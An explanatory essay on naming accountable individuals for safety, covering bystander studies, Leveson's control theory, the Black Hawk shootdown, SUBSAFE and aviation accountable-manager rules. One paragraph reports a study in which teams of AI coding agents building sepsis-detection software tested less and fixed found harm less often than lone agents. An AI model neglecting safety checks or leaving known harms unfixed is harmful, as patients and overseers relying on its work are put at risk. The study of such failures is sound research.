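# Named-individual accountability for safety: accountable managers, senior managers regimes and frontier AI

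## Why shared responsibility weakens and what naming a person changes

Named-individual accountability for safety means giving one identified person a defined duty and holding them personally answerable for it. Aviation and banking both have it in law. To get official approval, an airline or aircraft repair firm must name an accountable manager, who has the corporate authority to fund the work and ensure it meets the required standard. Since 2016, banks in the United Kingdom have operated under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which assigns specific duties to individual executives. The same approach might suit frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, where many people help decide whether a model is safe to release.

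The case for naming an accountable person starts from two problems with shared responsibility. Before an accident, people who share a duty tend to leave it to each other, because each feels less responsible for acting when others could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. After an accident, an investigator struggles to say whose failure it was because so many people contributed.

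### The seizure experiment

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it prompted an experiment. The social psychologists Darley and Latané invited 72 students to discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). The other voices were recordings. One voice, a man who had said he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and call for help. Only his microphone was live, so the student could not tell what anyone else was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

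Of the students who thought that they alone could hear the fit, 85% reported it before the voice cut off, about two minutes in. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The groups were small (13 students in the first and the last), so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the trend was statistically clear.

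Darley and Latané gave three reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are present: the pressure to act is shared, the blame for not acting is shared too, and each person can assume that someone else is already helping. Indifference was a poor explanation, since students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. A questionnaire on social responsibility also did not predict who would help. Students said that the presence of others had not affected what they did. If companies are similar, hiring conscientious people will not solve the problem, and the people involved may not notice it.

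Many later studies have found the same effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that bystanders reduced helping by a modest amount, about a third of a standard deviation. The effect shrank when the situation was plainly dangerous. In one experiment reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

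A victim in a crowd is not necessarily less likely to get help. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. But help came more slowly from groups in the experiment. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, the man had about a 50% chance of help from a lone listener and none from a group of five. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied 219 public conflicts that security cameras had recorded in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Somebody intervened in 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would.

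A safety problem inside a company is probably more like the intercom case than the street fight, because it tends to be ambiguous and slow, and people in one team often cannot see what another team is doing about it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists explain the same behaviour without appealing to feelings of duty. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game Diekmann introduced in 1985, each of *n* people can give up something worth *c* to secure a benefit worth *b* to everyone, with *b* larger than *c*. Only one person needs to act, and they all decide at once, without talking.

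Suppose that everyone acts with the same probability *p*. A person who acts ends up with *b* − *c* for certain. A person who waits gets *b* if at least one of the others acts, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). People will be torn between acting and waiting only when the two are worth the same:

*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)]

That simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. So each person holds back with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and all *n* hold back together with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If acting costs a quarter of what it is worth to each person, the numbers come out like this:

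| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

As the group grows, the last column climbs towards 25%.

Experiments support the middle column much better than the last. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. In the experiment reported in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), participants watched another person lose money until someone paid to stop the loss. Most people helped at once when they were the only one who could. They tended to wait several seconds in pairs and longer in groups of four. Yet the victims did better in the larger groups, because about 30% of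 participants never helped anyone and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people.

People depart further from the theory when they care about the work. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 online workers screened comments for hate speech and were then asked for one volunteer per team to do another round. Between 51% and 55% volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size began to matter only when the experimenters made clear that the extra work had no purpose beyond the pay. Safety staff presumably do care about their work, so the table is a poor guide to how often none of them will act. But if half of a 300-person team does a job that needs one person, the team still has a coordination problem. The stronger objections to shared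 duties are that they cause delay and duplicated effort, and that some tasks are missed because nobody knows they exist.

### What a name changes

If one of the *n* people is named to the whole group, the others can safely wait, and the named person knows that they will. Waiting is then worth nothing to the named person and acting is worth *b* − *c*, so the named person acts. Nobody is worse off than under the guessing game, where everyone could expect *b* − *c* on average, however large the group. The named person still gets *b* − *c*, and everyone else now gets the full *b*.

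Announcing who is responsible matters as much as choosing that person. The Psychologist also reported a market game with over 2,000 players, from which Kyle Thomas and colleagues concluded that bystanders act partly on guesses about what other bystanders know. If the appointment were kept private, everyone else would still have to rely on such guesses.

The algebra assumes that the named person notices the problem, can do something about it and has a reason to. Noticing is the first step in Latané and Darley's account of helping, as described in EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*. The bystander must then see the event as an emergency and accept that it is their job to act. Differences in ability can help. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* describes a field experiment in which people heard someone fall from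 a ladder. Trained nurses were as likely to help with an observer present as without one, while students were less likely to help when an observer was present. The obvious person to name is whoever can act most easily.

Naming a person may not give them enough reason to act. An executive may lose far more by stopping a product launch than they personally gain from the added safety, so that *c* exceeds *b* and naming them achieves nothing by itself. With a penalty *s* for failing to act, the executive compares *b* − *c* with −*s* and acts whenever *c* is less than *b* + *s*. Of Campos-Mercade's participants, 30% never helped. Naming a participant at random, with nothing to hold them to the task, might well pick someone who does nothing, and everyone else would by then have stopped watching.

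Some direct evidence that naming works comes from everyday settings. Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach and a suitcase in city cafeterias (*Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, 1975). On the beach, only about one person in five stepped in when the owner had not spoken to them, according to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'*. People who had agreed to watch the owner's things were more likely to notice the theft and to stop it. Accepting a duty therefore seems to change what a person pays attention to, which is encouraging for anyone who wants safety managers to find problems early. But these people had only promised to help a stranger for a few minutes, so the result may not carry over to a job held for years.

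More recently, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026, *Aligning AI Teams*) compared naming one AI agent as responsible with telling every agent in a team that it was responsible. The agents were language models that carry out tasks on their own. In each team, a managing agent split a programming job among eight coding agents. They had to build software that identifies hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and their instructions set a safety goal and a cost goal that no software could meet together. With the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than software that a single agent built alone. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often than agents working alone, and they were less likely to fix harm when they found it.

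Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the safety gap. Making one agent the safety lead, with power to change any file, worked on three of the models and unevenly on the other two. Adding a written safety specification made the result more reliable. On a second task, a news recommender, a lead alone helped inconsistently. The agents were Claude models, so the result applies to people only by analogy. The lead faced no penalty, so any improvement from the appointment came from having a clear task and the power to carry it out.

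### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it afterwards. The political theorist Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thought that both responses distort what responsibility means, and argued for judging individuals by whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion.

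In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson rejected the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it cleared one person it would clear all the others too, and no one would be responsible. Ignorance is also a weak excuse. An oil executive can be responsible without having foreseen which drilling crew would skip which step, since anyone competent knows that strong pressure to finish quickly makes skipped steps likely.

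Thompson conceded that the individual faults behind a great disaster, even added together, can look far too small for the harm. He proposed appointing particular people in advance to watch how the organisation works and to fix its weaknesses or recommend fixes. If they neglect that task, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many people caused the disaster. This also answers much of the worry that naming people creates scapegoats, because overseers are blamed for neglecting their own duty and not for everything that went wrong. It works only if the overseer could have done the job. Thompson asked that overseers be independent and well informed, but admitted that these aims conflict, since the best information comes from friendly colleagues.

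### Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability

People often confuse responsibility, authority, accountability and legal liability. A responsibility is a defined task or outcome that a person is assigned to see to. Suppose a council gives Ana responsibility for keeping the water clean in a town swimming pool. Her authority is the power, money and information she needs to do this, such as the right to close the pool, a budget for chemicals and daily test results. Her accountability is her duty to explain her conduct to someone who can impose consequences, in this case the head of leisure services, who can discipline or dismiss her. Legal liability is exposure to a court's order to pay or to a legal penalty. If a swimmer falls ill, a court might order the council to pay compensation even if Ana did everything properly.

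A person can have some of the four without the others. If Ana needs permission to close the pool and getting it takes a week, she has the responsibility without the authority. If she can close it herself but nobody ever asks her about the test results, she has both but no accountability. Public apologies make it harder to tell which of the four a person had. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned when the company's emissions cheating came to light in 2015, and as Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* put it, he "accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing". His resignation left unclear what he had been assigned to prevent and whether he had failed to prevent it.

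### The parts of a regime

Any scheme of named accountability needs five parts, and a scheme can be strong in one and feeble in another.

- A map of the safety responsibilities and who holds each one. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson draws hers as a diagram of the commands and feedback that keep a system safe.
- A person for each responsibility, whose name the others know and who is fit for the task.
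- Power to match, meaning the authority described above. The aviation rule puts most of its weight here.
- A standard for judging whether the person did enough. Without one, the named person answers for bad luck.
- A sanction for falling short, which may be a fine, a ban from the industry or the loss of a job.

Managers often call the result "single-point accountability", meaning that each responsibility has one owner. People misread the phrase as meaning that one executive answers for everything. A large firm may have dozens of owners, and one person may hold several responsibilities, as long as no responsibility has two owners who can each wait for the other to act.

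## Leveson's case for giving every safety responsibility an owner

The engineering argument for giving each safety responsibility an owner comes mainly from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) starts from her theory of why accidents happen, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process). In STAMP, an accident happens because nobody kept the system within safe limits. A broken part, which engineers have traditionally looked for, is only one way this can happen.

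Some accidents involve no broken parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for engineers applying the theory, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could cut the engines. Unfolding the legs also set off false signals, which was normal for the sensors, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Every part had worked as designed, so checking the parts one at a time would not have found the problem.

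### The control loop

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. For example, if Ana looks after the water in a town swimming pool, she is the controller. Her control actions include adding chlorine and closing the pool, and her feedback is the daily test results. Her process model is what she believes about the state of the water and how it will respond to her actions. Her goal, which Leveson calls a safety constraint, is that swimmers must not be exposed to contaminated water.

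Ana can fail in four ways. She can take no action when the water needs it, take a harmful action such as adding far too much chlorine, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long. Leveson thinks that a wrong process model often lies behind such failures. If the test kit is faulty, Ana will believe that the water is clean and keep the pool open, and telling her to be more careful won't help.

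Ana is also part of a loop run by the head of leisure services, who gives her a budget and instructions and gets reports back. The council does the same with the head of leisure services. Leveson calls the whole arrangement, from lawmakers down to the chlorine pump, a safety control structure. People higher up need process models too, though less detailed ones. The head of an oil company cannot know the condition of every valve, but needs a fair idea of how safe each refinery is.

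### When several people control the same thing

Leveson adopts the psychologist Jacques Leplat's idea that accidents are most likely where two controllers run neighbouring processes with a shared boundary or share control of the same process. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. Leplat cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents causing material damage happened where teams worked on something together, although such work made up only a small part of all work.

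Sometimes each controller assumes that another has already acted. In 1999 a US military communications satellite ended up in a useless orbit because someone had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into a file that helped to steer the rocket. Several groups shared the testing, but none tested the software with the file meant for the flight, because each thought another group was doing it. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the rocket another $433 million.

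Unlike the students in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, the rocket's testers did not know that anything was wrong. Each group believed that the test was being taken care of, so they needed to know who was responsible for it. Threatening them all with punishment for skipping it might have made little difference.

Two controllers can also give conflicting orders. In 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. The pilots received instructions for avoiding each other from an automatic system on board, and different instructions from an air traffic controller. One crew followed the system's instructions and the other followed the controller's, and the aircraft collided. They would have missed each other if both crews had followed the system or both had followed the controller.

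Overlapping responsibilities can provide a backup, because one person may catch a problem that another misses. Leveson accepts this up to a point. In the United States the drug regulator, the manufacturers and doctors all watch for side effects, and she regards the duplication as helpful if they share what they find. It is much less helpful if each relies on the others. After a deadly outbreak of *E. coli* in the water supply of Walkerton, Ontario, investigators found that three public bodies were supposed to make sure the waterworks fixed the faults inspectors had found. The local health office assumed that the environment ministry was following up, but the ministry had lost part of its budget and was not doing so. The waterworks' own commissioners knew nothing about running a water supply and left it to their manager.

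A backup can also make people careless. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second rubber seal in case the first one failed. The second seal gave managers the confidence to launch in cold weather, but the seals were not independent, and when the first failed it led the second to fail too. Two safety reviewers who relied on the same flawed test report would not be independent either.

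Under Leveson's argument, two people can check the same thing, but somebody has to decide who checks what, whose instruction to follow if they disagree, and how each will learn what the other has found.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

Leveson's longest example of failed assignments of responsibility is a friendly-fire accident. On 14 April 1994, in clear skies over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The American-led force had kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area for nearly three years to protect Kurdish refugees. Its commanders knew that their pilots might shoot at friendly aircraft, and had set up radio checks, electronic identification, strict rules about when to fire, and a radar plane to control air traffic.

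The main responsibilities looked reasonable on paper:

| Who | Assigned to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| En route controller, radar plane | Control aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone | Kept the helicopters after they entered the zone, then lost track of them |
| Zone controller, radar plane | Control all aircraft inside the zone | Never spoke to the helicopters |
| Surveillance officer, radar plane | Track unidentified aircraft throughout the zone | Believed that her area lay south of the zone |
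| Senior director, radar plane | Supervise the controllers | Did not respond to an alert about the helicopters' last position |
| Airborne commander, radar plane | Make sure that pilots followed the rules on firing | Did not realise that the pilots were about to fire |
| Lead F-15 pilot | Identify the aircraft and report to the airborne commander | Took them for Iraqi helicopters and fired without reporting |

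The controllers' practice had drifted from the written plan. Army helicopters usually flew only a short way into the zone, to a village called Zakhu. Handing them over to the zone controller for a few minutes seemed a waste of effort, so the en route controller kept control of them. This worked for short flights, but on 14 April the helicopters were carrying senior officers to a town deep inside the zone. The pilots radioed that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", but the en route controller did not know which town "Lima" was and did not look it up.

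Then the helicopters flew in among mountains and faded from the radar. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to mark their last known position. Nobody acknowledged it, and it disappeared after 60 seconds. About a minute after the F-15s reported entering the zone, the en route controller removed the last symbol for the helicopters.

The lead F-15 pilot picked up something on radar and asked the radar plane about it. The zone controller saw nothing there. When the pilot asked again, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly. The pilots flew past for a quick look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds and fired. The encounter lasted about seven minutes.

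The commander of the radar plane's mission crew testified that nobody was responsible for watching the helicopters. The en route controller said the procedures for handing over aircraft applied only to fighters. Another controller said an instructor had told the crew about helicopters in the zone: "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

The airborne commander had the responsibility and the authority to stop the attack, but he had very poor information. He assumed that the helicopters had landed, and he could not read the symbols on his radar screen. When the lead pilot radioed "engaged", he thought it meant that the fighters were going down to take a look. He also expected the pilots to ask him before firing, as the rules required.

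The problem extended to levels of command above the radar plane. The Army ran the helicopters from one base, while the Air Force ran the fighters from another and had tactical control of every aircraft in the zone. When the mission changed in 1991, commanders abolished the post that coordinated the two and did not replace it. The Army sent details of the flight to the joint staff, who never passed them to the people briefing the F-15 pilots. F-16 pilots based across the street did get the helicopters' flight times, because their staff went and collected them.

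The general in overall command flew with the F-16s. He saw the helicopter times in their briefings and assumed every squadron had them. He had also flown as a passenger on the helicopters, heard their pilots report their positions, and concluded that the radar plane was following them. His process model was wrong because he got his feedback from people for whom the system seemed to work.

Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the shootdown, put more weight on the crew. They had never trained together as a full team, and a broken console had forced the en route controller to sit away from the zone controller. Leveson is not convinced, because controllers who sat side by side did not hand over helicopters either, and experienced instructors were just as confused about whose job it was. She seems right about the handover. The two controllers might have talked more if they had sat together, but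 neither knew where the helicopters were by then, so it is hard to say whether talking would have helped.

Much of the evidence is testimony from people who were facing possible prosecution, and some of them changed their stories, so it is risky to rely on any one person's account of what they believed. The evidence for the missing coordinator, the unshared flight times and the lack of a procedure for helicopters depends less on anyone's memory of a few frantic minutes.

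The Air Force was already in tactical control of the helicopters, so naming one more responsible person would probably not have prevented the accident. That person would also have needed the flight plan and a way to reach the fighters. The changes made afterwards covered both duties and communication. Commanders told the radar crews to watch the whole zone and periodically broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters. Helicopter pilots had to contact the radar plane at least every 20 minutes while flying. Investigators had counted 130 factors behind the accident, but only the senior director faced a court martial, which acquitted him.

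### What Leveson asks for

In chapter 13 of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes making everyone responsible for safety as "a well-meaning misunderstanding of what is required". Everyone should try to work safely, but someone must have the job of making sure that the organisation meets its safety goals. Managers of the US missile programme in the 1950s learned this from experience. They thought safety too important to give to any one group, so they made it everybody's responsibility. Many incidents followed, especially where one subsystem met another.

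Leveson wants an organisation to write down each safety responsibility and assign it explicitly. Whoever holds a responsibility must be accountable for it and have the authority, controls, feedback and lines of communication needed to carry it out. This applies to senior managers and regulators as well as operators. Her chapter 4 extends the requirement to every part of a safety control structure, and chapter 13 adds a long checklist of duties, from keeping a hazard log to making sure that someone acts on the findings of accident investigations. Leveson and Thomas return to the subject in chapter 7 of their handbook, on designing a safety management system.

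By accountability Leveson does not mainly mean punishment, since she thinks that blame discourages people from reporting problems.

Chapter 8 gives a method for finding out whether an organisation meets the standard:

1. List the safety requirements for the whole system.
2. Match each requirement to the people responsible for meeting it, and look for requirements that have no owner or several.
3. Ask how each owner could fall short, for example by approving something unsafe, deciding too late, or making a good decision that nobody acts on.
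4. Wherever people share a responsibility, ask what would happen if each left it to the other or if they gave conflicting orders.
5. Look for the causes, such as missing information, too little time or pressure from above, and change the structure to remove them.

Leveson calls step 2 a gap analysis. UK banks must draw up a comparable document, the responsibilities map, though it covers how the whole firm is run.

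Leveson and colleagues at MIT applied the method to NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA had set up a new technical authority, independent of the managers who ran the shuttle programme, and had given certain engineers the power to approve technical decisions. Engineers could take concerns to these approvers, but had no one to go to with concerns about an approver. The plans also made no one responsible for ensuring that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions.

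Experts who interviewed the people involved for NASA's own review found about 100 risks. The MIT team found about 250, including all of NASA's. The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the team also looked at Congress and the White House, and NASA may have considered some of the extra risks and dropped them. A longer list also does not by itself make a shuttle safer. The two gaps are better evidence for the method because they are specific, simple to fix, and easy for people inside an organisation to overlook.

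Leveson expects most organisations to split the duties on her checklist among many people, with some doing the work and others overseeing it, rather than put one boss in charge of safety. She warns against a separate safety department that has no influence over design, and thinks the quality assurance department is the worst place to put safety, because people will then treat it as something to check at the end. But she also wants safety decisions to be independent of the managers who answer for cost and schedule. A single executive would have to be both closely involved and independent, which is difficult, but the US Navy found a way to divide the work.

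### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. Thresher had gone to sea even though inspectors at its last overhaul had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of its joints would have been substandard.

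Fifty-four days after the sinking, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. Its only aims are to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes cover fires, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE divides power among three groups:

- Programme managers answer for the cost, schedule and quality of their submarines. They can choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved.
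- An independent technical authority sets the technical standards and decides which designs are acceptable. It does not have to deliver a submarine on time.
- An independent safety and quality assurance authority runs the programme and checks that everyone complies. Its engineers can challenge both of the other groups.

People in the programme call this the three-legged stool. Three groups control one submarine, and the Navy avoids many of the problems of shared control by giving each group a different decision. A programme manager who is running late cannot relax a standard, and does not have to guess whether someone else has approved the design. If programme managers complain that the safety requirements will make them miss their targets, senior leaders back the requirements.

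Individuals are accountable too. Workers who open up a critical part of a submarine sign a record of what they did and how they restored it. The Navy will not certify work without evidence that someone else can verify, however good the worker is. Since 1986 its auditors have also inspected headquarters, because the Navy realised it had been checking the submarines but not the people who managed them.

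Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 15 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. From 1963 until Leveson's book came out in 2011, it lost no submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 15 more, so luck is not a plausible explanation. In 2005 USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died, but the hull held and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

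It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the division of power. The Navy also introduced better valves, a redesigned emergency surfacing system, stricter inspections and yearly training that includes a film about the Thresher. Fourteen of the 15 submarines lost earlier were non-nuclear, many of them decades older in design, so the earlier loss rate may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the changes.

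The 1968 sinking of USS Scorpion is weak evidence that SUBSAFE certification would have saved it. The Navy had postponed the submarine's SUBSAFE inspections to get it back to sea sooner, but a later investigation found that one of its own torpedoes had most likely exploded inside the torpedo room, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons.

Even so, SUBSAFE shows that a large organisation can keep safety responsibilities clear for decades without giving them all to one person. It involved about 40,000 people, many of them working for private contractors. A company copying it would also need leaders willing to let a product ship late, and Leveson admits that the Navy's basic goals differ from those of a business.

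### Responsibility modelling

The software engineer Ian Sommerville and colleagues developed a simpler way to look for weak assignments, called responsibility modelling. The modeller draws each responsibility, links it to the person or organisation that holds it, and adds the information and other resources that the holder needs. The modeller then looks for six kinds of weakness, most of which appear in the Black Hawk and Überlingen accidents:

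- Unassigned: nobody holds the responsibility. No one on the radar plane had the job of monitoring helicopters in the zone.
- Duplicated: several people hold it without agreeing who does what. At Überlingen the pilots had two sources of instructions.
- Uncommunicated: the organisation has assigned it but the holder does not know. The surveillance officer thought that the no-fly zone was outside her area.
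- Misassigned: the holder lacks the skill or resources to carry it out. The airborne commander could not read his radar screen.
- Overloaded: the holder has too much to do. On the night of the Überlingen collision, one controller was switching between two consoles while a colleague rested.
- Fragile: everything depends on one person, with no substitute. Coordination between the Army and the Air Force suffered when a key person left.

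A chart that only lists names would show which responsibilities are unassigned and perhaps which are duplicated. To find the other problems, someone has to ask the people named what they think their job is, what information reaches them and who covers for them when they are away.

Philippa Ryan and colleagues adapted the idea to AI-based systems in *What's my role?*. They break responsibility down into statements that a particular actor is responsible for a particular occurrence, and they separate the duties of a role from causal, moral and legal responsibility. One example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a human operator sat behind the wheel. They worry that an operator in this position can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for the behaviour of a system that someone else built and the operator may not have understood.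 Including the developers and managers in the model makes it easier to see what each of them should have done before the operator got into the car.

Any such model goes out of date. The assignments on the radar plane were once clear, but they broke down as crews found quicker ways to work and people left without being replaced. The same could happen to an organisation that draws a model once and never updates it, so keeping the model current also needs an owner.

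## How aviation's accountable manager works

Aviation law makes one person, the accountable manager, responsible for an organisation's compliance and requires that person to have power over its money. This power matters because a head of maintenance who cannot buy spare parts cannot keep aircraft safe, however clear the job description is. Airlines, repair firms and manufacturers must all name an accountable manager, and an organisation with nobody in the post can lose its approval.

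### The rule in Europe and Britain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the rule for EU airlines, ORO.GEN.210, along with guidance on how to meet it. An airline must appoint an accountable manager with enough authority to ensure that all its activities can be funded and are carried out as the law requires. The manager is also responsible for setting up and maintaining an effective management system. The airline must also nominate one or more people to keep it in compliance, and they answer to the accountable manager.

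Britain kept the European rules when it left the EU and has since amended some of them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.30 Personnel Requirements* covers firms that maintain aircraft. *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* covers firms that manage continuing airworthiness, which means planning an aircraft's inspections and repairs over its life and making sure they happen. *21.A.145 Resources* covers manufacturers.

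| Organisation | What the accountable manager must have the authority to ensure | Other duties in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | All activities can be financed and carried out to the legal requirements | Maintain an effective management system |
| Maintenance firm | All maintenance can be financed and carried out to the legal requirements | Provide the resources, promote the safety policy, show a basic understanding of the rules |
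| Continuing airworthiness firm | All airworthiness management can be financed and carried out to the legal requirements | The same as for a maintenance firm |
| Manufacturer | All production meets the required standards | Nominate a person to keep the firm in compliance |

The manufacturers' rule does not mention finance, but the guidance does. In the UK CAA's *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements*, the accountable manager has to ensure that the necessary resources are available and properly used. For makers of light aircraft, the UK CAA's *AMC-ELA No 1 to 21.A.145(c) Approval requirements* goes further and says the firm should show that the accountable manager can control production "up to the point of stopping production when adequate resources cannot be provided". This seems the most useful way to read the financing rule in general, because no manager can guarantee that a company will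 have enough money, but one with real authority can reduce the work to what the company can afford to do properly.

A licensed airline that also holds a continuing airworthiness approval must have the same accountable manager for both. If two executives held the posts, each might expect the other to pay for a repair.

### The international and American versions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that governments put into national law. Its standard on safety management, Annex 19, uses the term accountable executive. *Safety Accountabilities and Responsibilities* describes this as the person with ultimate responsibility and accountability for the organisation's safety management system, whatever other functions they have. A safety management system is a formal way of finding hazards, deciding how serious they are and checking that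 the precautions work. The organisation must also appoint a safety manager and identify what every other manager is accountable for.

A new version of ICAO's Annex 19 is due to apply from 26 November 2026. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) says it extends safety management systems to certified heliports, to operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, and to the firms that maintain those aircraft. All of them will therefore need an accountable executive, unless their government notifies ICAO that its own rules differ. According to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), governments must also periodically assess each organisation's safety management system. Previously, ICAO only recommended that they review each organisation's safety performance.

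The American rule is more explicit about power. Under the FAA's *Part 5 Safety Management Systems* (2025), from the Federal Aviation Administration, the accountable executive must meet four conditions:

- They are the final authority over the operations that the certificate allows.
- They control the money those operations need.
- They control the staff those operations need.
- They keep ultimate responsibility for how safely the operations perform.

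The accountable executive signs the safety policy, reviews safety performance regularly and directs action when it is substandard. Organisations must also state which levels of management can accept a safety risk. Otherwise, a junior manager might accept a risk that the accountable executive would have refused, and the executive might never hear about it.

The FAA first required airlines to have an accountable executive in 2015. In 2024 it extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies, and manufacturers that hold both the design and production approvals for a product. In a 2020 law passed after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress had called for manufacturers to be included. Existing operators and manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to comply. A pilot who runs a charter business alone is exempt from many of the provisions, such as the duty to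 designate other managers, but must still serve as the accountable executive.

### Nomination and signature

An airline applying for its operating certificate should give the regulator the accountable manager's name, position, qualifications and work experience. Under EASA's guidance, it should also explain how that person will ensure that all activities can be financed. Replacing the accountable manager later can affect the certificate, so the airline needs the regulator's approval first. British regulators also approve banks' senior managers in advance.

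The accountable manager then signs a statement in the firm's manual. The UK CAA's *AMC1 CAMO.A.300(a)(1) Continuing airworthiness management exposition (CAME)* has model wording that firms can use unchanged. The signatory endorses the procedures in the manual, confirms that staff must comply with them, and acknowledges that the regulator can limit, suspend or revoke the firm's approval if the firm fails to meet its obligations. For a licensed airline, losing this approval also invalidates the certificate it needs to fly. A new accountable manager should sign as soon as possible.

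After signing, an accountable manager would find it hard to claim they did not know the manual existed. But they sign on behalf of the organisation, and the only penalty in the statement applies to the organisation's approval, not to the person signing.

### When the accountable manager is not the chief executive

Regulators usually expect the accountable manager to be the chief executive, because the chief executive already controls the money. An organisation can choose someone else, but it must show the regulator that this person has direct access to the chief executive and has been allocated enough funding for the planned work. The UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements* sets this test for maintenance firms, and EASA has the same test for airlines. In the continuing airworthiness manual, the chief executive also countersigns the accountable manager's statement.

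The funding test is stronger than the direct access test, because a manager can spend an allocated budget without asking the chief executive, who can refuse a request for money. The chief executive could still reduce the budget the following year. The guidance does not say how long the funding must last or what should happen if the company cuts it.

### Why technical knowledge is optional

The same British guidance says that an accountable manager does not necessarily need technical knowledge, because the firm's manual defines the maintenance standards. Engineers write the manual, the regulator approves it, and the accountable manager provides the staff, tools and time to follow it. The people nominated to report to the accountable manager in a maintenance firm must have relevant experience and a working knowledge of the regulation, while the accountable manager needs only a "basic understanding"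 of it.

Manufacturers face a slightly higher bar. Their accountable manager should know enough to answer the regulator on major issues and make the necessary improvements.

This division of labour fits Leveson's view that people higher up need a less detailed picture of the system than those below them, provided it is accurate. It also lets the regulator insist on someone powerful, such as a chief executive, even though few of them could pass an engineering exam. But it relies on the manual being right. If the manual leaves out a hazard, an accountable manager with no technical background is unlikely to notice and must depend on somebody else to speak up.

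### The managers below

An airline must nominate people to manage four areas, which the UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.135 Personnel requirements* lists as flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness. These nominated persons do most of the airline's daily safety work. According to EASA, they should be contracted for enough hours to do the job, have someone to cover for them when they are away, and not hold the same post at another airline unless the regulators agree.

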